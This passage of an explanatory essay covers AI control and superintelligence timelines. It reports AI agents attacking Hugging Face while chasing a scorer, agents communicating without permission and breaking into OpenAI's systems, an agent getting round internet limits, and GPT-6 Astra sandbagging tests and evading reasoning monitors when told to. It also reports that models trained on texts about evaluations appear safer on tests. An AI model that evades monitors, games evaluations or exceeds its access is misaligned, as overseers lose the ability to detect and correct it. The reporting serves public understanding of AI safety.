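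METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also says it cannot rule out that the analysing agents lied, though it found no specific case. The investigators did not discover some of their agents' mistakes for some time, which is the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe. But they did discover them, and they could not have finished in the time they had without AI. The agents' reasoning was also mostly in readable English. People could largely work out what had happened and why, but only after the attack.

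OpenAI limited the investigation to the week from July 7 to July 13. The investigation did not cover the earlier cases of agents communicating without permission during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the cuts it mentions.

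### Reasoning that is harder to read

The investigators could learn the agents' motives because current models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers call this text the chain of thought and use other AI models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring would have a good chance of catching a plot early if models kept revealing their plans this way.

The trend in 2026 was toward models that are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed assigned sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence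 of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. It also stressed that these results come largely from tests in which the model had instructions to evade its monitors.

According to Forkast's account of OpenAI's technical documentation, Astra controlled its reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra was told to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the misbehaviour. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that he was "deeply worried" by the trend, because monitoring a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now".

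Part of the concern is that Astra can pass information through the same layers of its network several times, which allows more thinking between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If less readable reasoning makes a model more capable, a company that keeps its models readable may fall behind, as in Vinge's argument about competition.

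OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, triggering about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. That comparison assumes the monitors work equally well on both models. If each model misbehaved 100 times, and the monitors caught 80 cases from the old model but only 40 from the new one, warnings would fall by half without any improvement in behaviour. This is less likely because the monitors also check a model's actions, which are harder to hide than its reasoning, and because Astra's evasions came mostly when testers asked for them. Still, a fall in warnings becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour as reasoning becomes harder to read.

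Progress from one model to the next is not guaranteed either. OpenAI said Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Weeks later, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed in September, the company shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its scope in internal tests. Optimists can point out that the tests revealed the fault and that the company acted on them. MIRI's main concern is what happens when a model is capable enough to pass those tests dishonestly.

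### Tests that models can recognise

In a 2026 study cited by Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work, and the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. This suggests that knowledge of testing can make a model look safer than it is. Many such texts are on the internet, where models get much of their training data.

Hiding a test is also becoming impractical. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that experts would grade their papers, partly because they think capable models would find out anyway. For their larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more likely to notice it was being tested. This removes one source of false reassurance but doesn't show how much the model noticed to begin with.

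Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being scored, and their attempts to satisfy the scorer led to the attack. It is therefore hard to say whether they would have behaved better or worse in ordinary work, without an impossible exercise or a score.

None of these systems is a superintelligence, and there are reasons to expect that the results will not carry over smoothly to one. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people. Dario Amodei also expects problems to become more likely when AI passes the human level, because it will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what it does. In the experiments so far, people could always check the results themselves, but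 with a superintelligence nobody could look up the right answer. Engels and colleagues knew which player was the Mafia, and the NeurIPS reviewers knew their subject better than the agents did.

Most of the figures about the strongest models also come from the companies that make them. OpenAI designed the tests that found Astra better aligned, and Anthropic rated its own Claude Opus 5.5 "low" for misalignment. Companies do sometimes publish results that embarrass them, as OpenAI did with Astra's reasoning. Outsiders can repeat many tests on a model once it is on sale, but not on the prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released it and has since cut off even its own researchers' access to it.

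## How much time there is and whether more can be gained

Even if control is possible, people have to develop adequate methods before somebody builds a superintelligence. Laws and treaties might delay superintelligence, and research might produce the methods sooner. Forecasters have published many estimates of when the first superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any of when adequate control methods will be ready.

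### When superintelligence might arrive

Paul Christiano, who used to be more optimistic than MIRI about timing and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave some of the shortest estimates in November 2026. In Toronto lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." By a takeover he means that AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

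The expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Together, the experts' two medians imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is demanding but still well short of superintelligence, so the panel and Christiano disagree by even more than the difference in dates.

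Other estimates fall in between, though they are often about different things. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance machine learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In September, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers that mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. MIRI wrote in December 2024 that it could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Kapoor and Narayanan expect transformative effects to take decades, but they are forecasting social change, which could be slow even if capabilities grow quickly.

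The panel answered before the autumn of 2026, when several people revised their views. One of Christiano's reasons is mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more advances in October than the whole previous decade had seen. He asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but pointed out that it also gets much more investment. The messiness may matter more than he allows, because a program can check a formal proof, whereas the agents that wrote two rejected NeurIPS papers failed at choosing and judging ideas.

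Christiano stresses that any number is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a model or similar past events to calculate it from. Geoffrey Hinton took a similar view in August, telling CNN that "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). After Christiano's lectures, Hinton called the possibility of a takeover within 18 months terrifying, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Hinton clearly takes Christiano seriously, but his alarm isn't an independent estimate.

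### Two years of progress in one

The best evidence about the first date comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and saw data on its unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report that the estimates depend on what METR measured.

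| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

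METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. METR says the figures could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress may have been unusually slow in the years before.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement, in which he accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder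 to check. His reason is plausible, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement about one of the most important measurements in the field.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it when it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold by mid-July, but it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low.

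On November 10 Anthropic announced, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had reached the threshold (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached the threshold. The finding is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough of the evidence for anyone else to judge it. In an earlier version of the filing, the company also admitted that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Wiener's worry about understanding a machine too late applies here to a company's understanding of its own research.

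### From a doubling to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that doubling the speed of AI progress takes much more than double the research effort. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half and only algorithms speed up, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

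Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so the work has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. She allows for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much work. Because good ideas become harder to find, she raises her estimate to about ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about twelve times as productive. This is close to her estimate, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

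Cotra says that if the acceleration keeps compounding, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her model also shows why this might not happen. Algorithms normally supply half of total progress, so for the total to reach four times the old rate, they would have to improve seven times as fast. That would take 7², or 49, times the original amount of research work, about five times as much as the first doubling needed, even before ideas get harder to find. The extrapolation holds only if better AI keeps supplying such increases in research work. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about this several times and has little confidence in the conclusion.

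Either a single doubling or repeated doublings in the speed of AI progress would bring superintelligence much closer. Suppose it is ten years away at the old rate. At twice that rate, it is five years away. If progress runs at twice the old rate in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, it is two and a half years away. If the doubling turns out to be an artefact of the index, it is still ten years away.

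The pace so far resembles *AI 2027*. Cotra's estimate for October 2026 lies between the scenario's speed-ups of 1.5 times in early 2026 and four times in March 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario and notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *AI 2027* could still be wrong about its later stages, which depend on AI taking over the judgement that people still supply.

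### Nobody has dated the solution

There is no comparable body of forecasts for the second date. Surveys usually cover catastrophe instead. In an interview with the Washington State public affairs channel TVW, Aaron Scher of MIRI cited an AI Impacts survey in which the median AI researcher gave roughly a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone if people kept building it.

Such a figure cannot show whether a researcher expects control to be ready before superintelligence arrives. Two researchers who consider failure fatal could both answer 10% for different reasons. One might be certain that superintelligence is coming and give control a 90% chance of being ready, while the other sees only a 20% chance of superintelligence but gives control a 50% chance of being ready.

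If developers proceed at full speed, Christiano sees significantly more than a 10% risk of losing control within a year and about a 33% chance of superintelligence in the same period. Assuming that all the risk comes from superintelligence, these estimates imply at least a 30% chance that people would lose control of it if it were built. In his lectures, he compared the overall chance of a takeover on the fastest path to a coin flip. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that in September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. That estimate may assume a different pace of development from the others, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how far he changed his mind.

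He didn't say when he expects a solution. He thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think any of the proposed fixes can be relied on yet. His main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit working on a theoretical method in case current methods fail completely.

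The few other estimates of how long a solution will take vary widely. OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, set a four-year goal that would have run out in July 2027. MIRI thinks in terms of generations of researchers, and Yampolskiy expects no solution at all. These are goals and impressions rather than tested forecasts. A forecasting question would be hard to write, and harder to resolve, because there is no agreed definition of success.

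### What a delay would buy

If control takes three more years of research and superintelligence is one year away, a two-year delay is just enough. If the research takes ten years, the same delay is seven years too short. The table shows the delay required for several combinations of these two timelines.

| | Control needs 3 years | Control needs 10 years | Control needs 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
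| Superintelligence is 1 year away | 2 years | 9 years | 29 years |
| Superintelligence is 5 years away | None | 5 years | 25 years |
| Superintelligence is 25 years away | None | None | 5 years |

If all nine combinations were equally likely, control would be ready in time in three of them with no delay, four with a two-year delay, six with a five-year delay, and seven with a ten-year delay. A modest delay can be worth having even if nobody knows either date, but it may not be enough, and if Yampolskiy is right, no finite delay would be enough.

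The table assumes that a year of delay gives safety researchers a full year of useful work. They might get more if AI speeds up their research too, or less if some of the hard problems Hubinger expects appear only in models more capable than today's. In that case, researchers who could study only existing models might spend a long pause on the wrong problems. MIRI would answer that developing the missing theory doesn't require more dangerous models.

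The timing of the delay also matters. One argument for delaying later is that researchers would then have better models to study and more capable AI to help them. Christiano thinks that developers should probably slow down now, because they lack the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters. This is a good reason to act early even for someone who expects a later pause to be the most useful, since a company that cannot stop on demand could not carry out that pause.

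### Companies that slow down by themselves

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause AI development for a while. In the summer of 2026, it found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve its security and do more tests (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). In September, it paused the training and use of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

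Pauses of this kind can fix a particular fault, but they change little in the table, where the shortest useful delay is two years. Rodriguez adds that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, and she blames competition, because each week a company waits gives rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025 OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

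In September Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His proposal includes outside evaluators who work inside the companies, capability thresholds, and a path to shared standards, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. METR then found that Anthropic was developing its models faster than ever. Public agreement had not yet slowed Amodei's own company, though this doesn't make him insincere, since he had asked everyone to slow down together.

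Reaching a threshold may also lead to measures short of a pause. Anthropic says it has reached its threshold for acceleration, and its policy now calls for recording all critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The company also plans more security research, more alignment tests and outside reviews. These measures would make a loss of control easier to notice. Anthropic lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

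In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI and wrote that the industry should depart from its "default path". Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. If each company will stop only when the others do, someone else has to coordinate them.

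### Bans that end on a condition

Some proposals would stop work on superintelligence until people know how to control it, rather than for a fixed period. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Because the ban has no end date, nobody has to guess how many years it will take to learn how to control a superintelligence. The drawback is that the ban might last for generations, or forever.

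Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim in the US Congress in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban the development and use of superintelligent systems, pause other advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency. An American law could stop American companies, which currently lead, but it would not bind anyone else.

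MIRI therefore wants an international halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using the AI they already have.

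Only a few countries would have to agree to a halt at first. According to the Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, so the American and Chinese governments have jurisdiction over about nine-tenths of it. Both accepted a limit on military AI in November 2024, when they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. But neither gave up much in that agreement, whereas a halt would require each to give up something it considers a major source of power.

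### What governments had agreed by November 2026

In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These checks might catch some dangerous systems before release, but the accord does not limit how fast the companies can build them.

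The United States and China also agreed that month to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments. Beijing calls the talks the "AI Dialogue", while the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American name isn't evidence that the two sides have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the stricter sense.

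Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week would advance the talks. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A shared alert channel could prevent a misunderstanding during an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. It would not postpone superintelligence, although later limits would probably need a channel like it.

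European leaders discussed AI as a strategic subject of its own for the first time at an informal meeting in Dublin on November 13. Hinton, who attended, wants developers to prove the safety of advanced models to an independent body before release, as drug companies do with medicines. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed making Europe less dependent on foreign AI and will return to the subject in February 2027. The goal of independence conflicts with Hinton's proposal, since Europe has less reason to slow down while it is trying to catch up.

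### Cheating, theft and rivals

An agreement to stop development does little if one side can secretly continue. The Korea Times article suggests starting with voluntary promises and independent evaluation, using the time gained to build ways of detecting secret development, and then moving to binding rules. This order makes sense politically, but the first stage would rely on trust when the parties have the least reason to trust each other.

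Counting chips could supply some of the missing verification, because advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. METR's findings make this method look less reliable, because if better algorithms are responsible for the recent acceleration, a country could make progress without visibly buying more chips. But chips would still matter in Cotra's model, because better algorithms come partly from experiments that need chips, and the AI systems that now do much of the work also run on them. A limit on computing power would therefore slow secret research without stopping it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such restrictions to weaken constantly. They might be right about a ban that has to last decades but wrong about one that has to last two years.

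Christiano worries more about theft than about rivals catching up on their own. Suppose a company builds a model, realizes it is dangerous and stops. If another country then steals the model, the company faces a competitor with the same abilities and perhaps less caution, and can no longer safely wait. He would pause improvements to frontier algorithms until both security and alignment are ready for them. On this view, a slowdown has to include better security, because without it a pause could leave people worse off than before.

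The most common objection in American politics to stopping development is that China would then build superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that an existential risk affects everyone and that China is worried about it too. He called it a "loser attitude" to give up on international policy so early. His reply is convincing if China's leaders believe that a superintelligence would escape their control too. If they expect to control it, they have a motive to continue, and negotiators would have to address whether control is possible.

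### Who would pay for the delay

Yann LeCun considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because AI will increasingly select the information people receive. Other sceptics told TVW that rules based on doomsday scenarios could favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. A licence for advanced research would favour them if only a few companies could get one. A universal ban would avoid this problem, but its inspectors would need considerable power over laboratories and data centres. Fithian argues that stopping would take power away from the industry's leaders and return the decision to democratic governments. Whether it would do so depends on the government. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist who denies that superintelligence is coming, thinks the real threat is authoritarian rule by people who use AI.

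Supporters of rapid development argue that a superintelligence might cure diseases and end poverty. Rodriguez replies that a slowdown would leave today's models in use, and that people have barely begun to exploit their potential for science and medicine. This answers the fear that a pause would switch AI off, but some cures may need more capable systems than we have. If so, a two-year delay would postpone those cures by two years, and people they might have saved would die in the meantime.

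Whether delaying superintelligence would save lives overall depends on how much the delay lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose a two-year delay lowers it by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, this saves 80 million lives on average, not counting future generations. However, roughly 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, a two-year delay would mean about 120 million deaths that would otherwise have been prevented. On these assumptions, the delay must lower the risk by 1.5 points to break even. No real system would end all deaths at once, so the actual break-even point is lower. But anyone who thinks that control needs thirty years, or that AI would stay under control anyway, would expect two more years to lower the risk very little.
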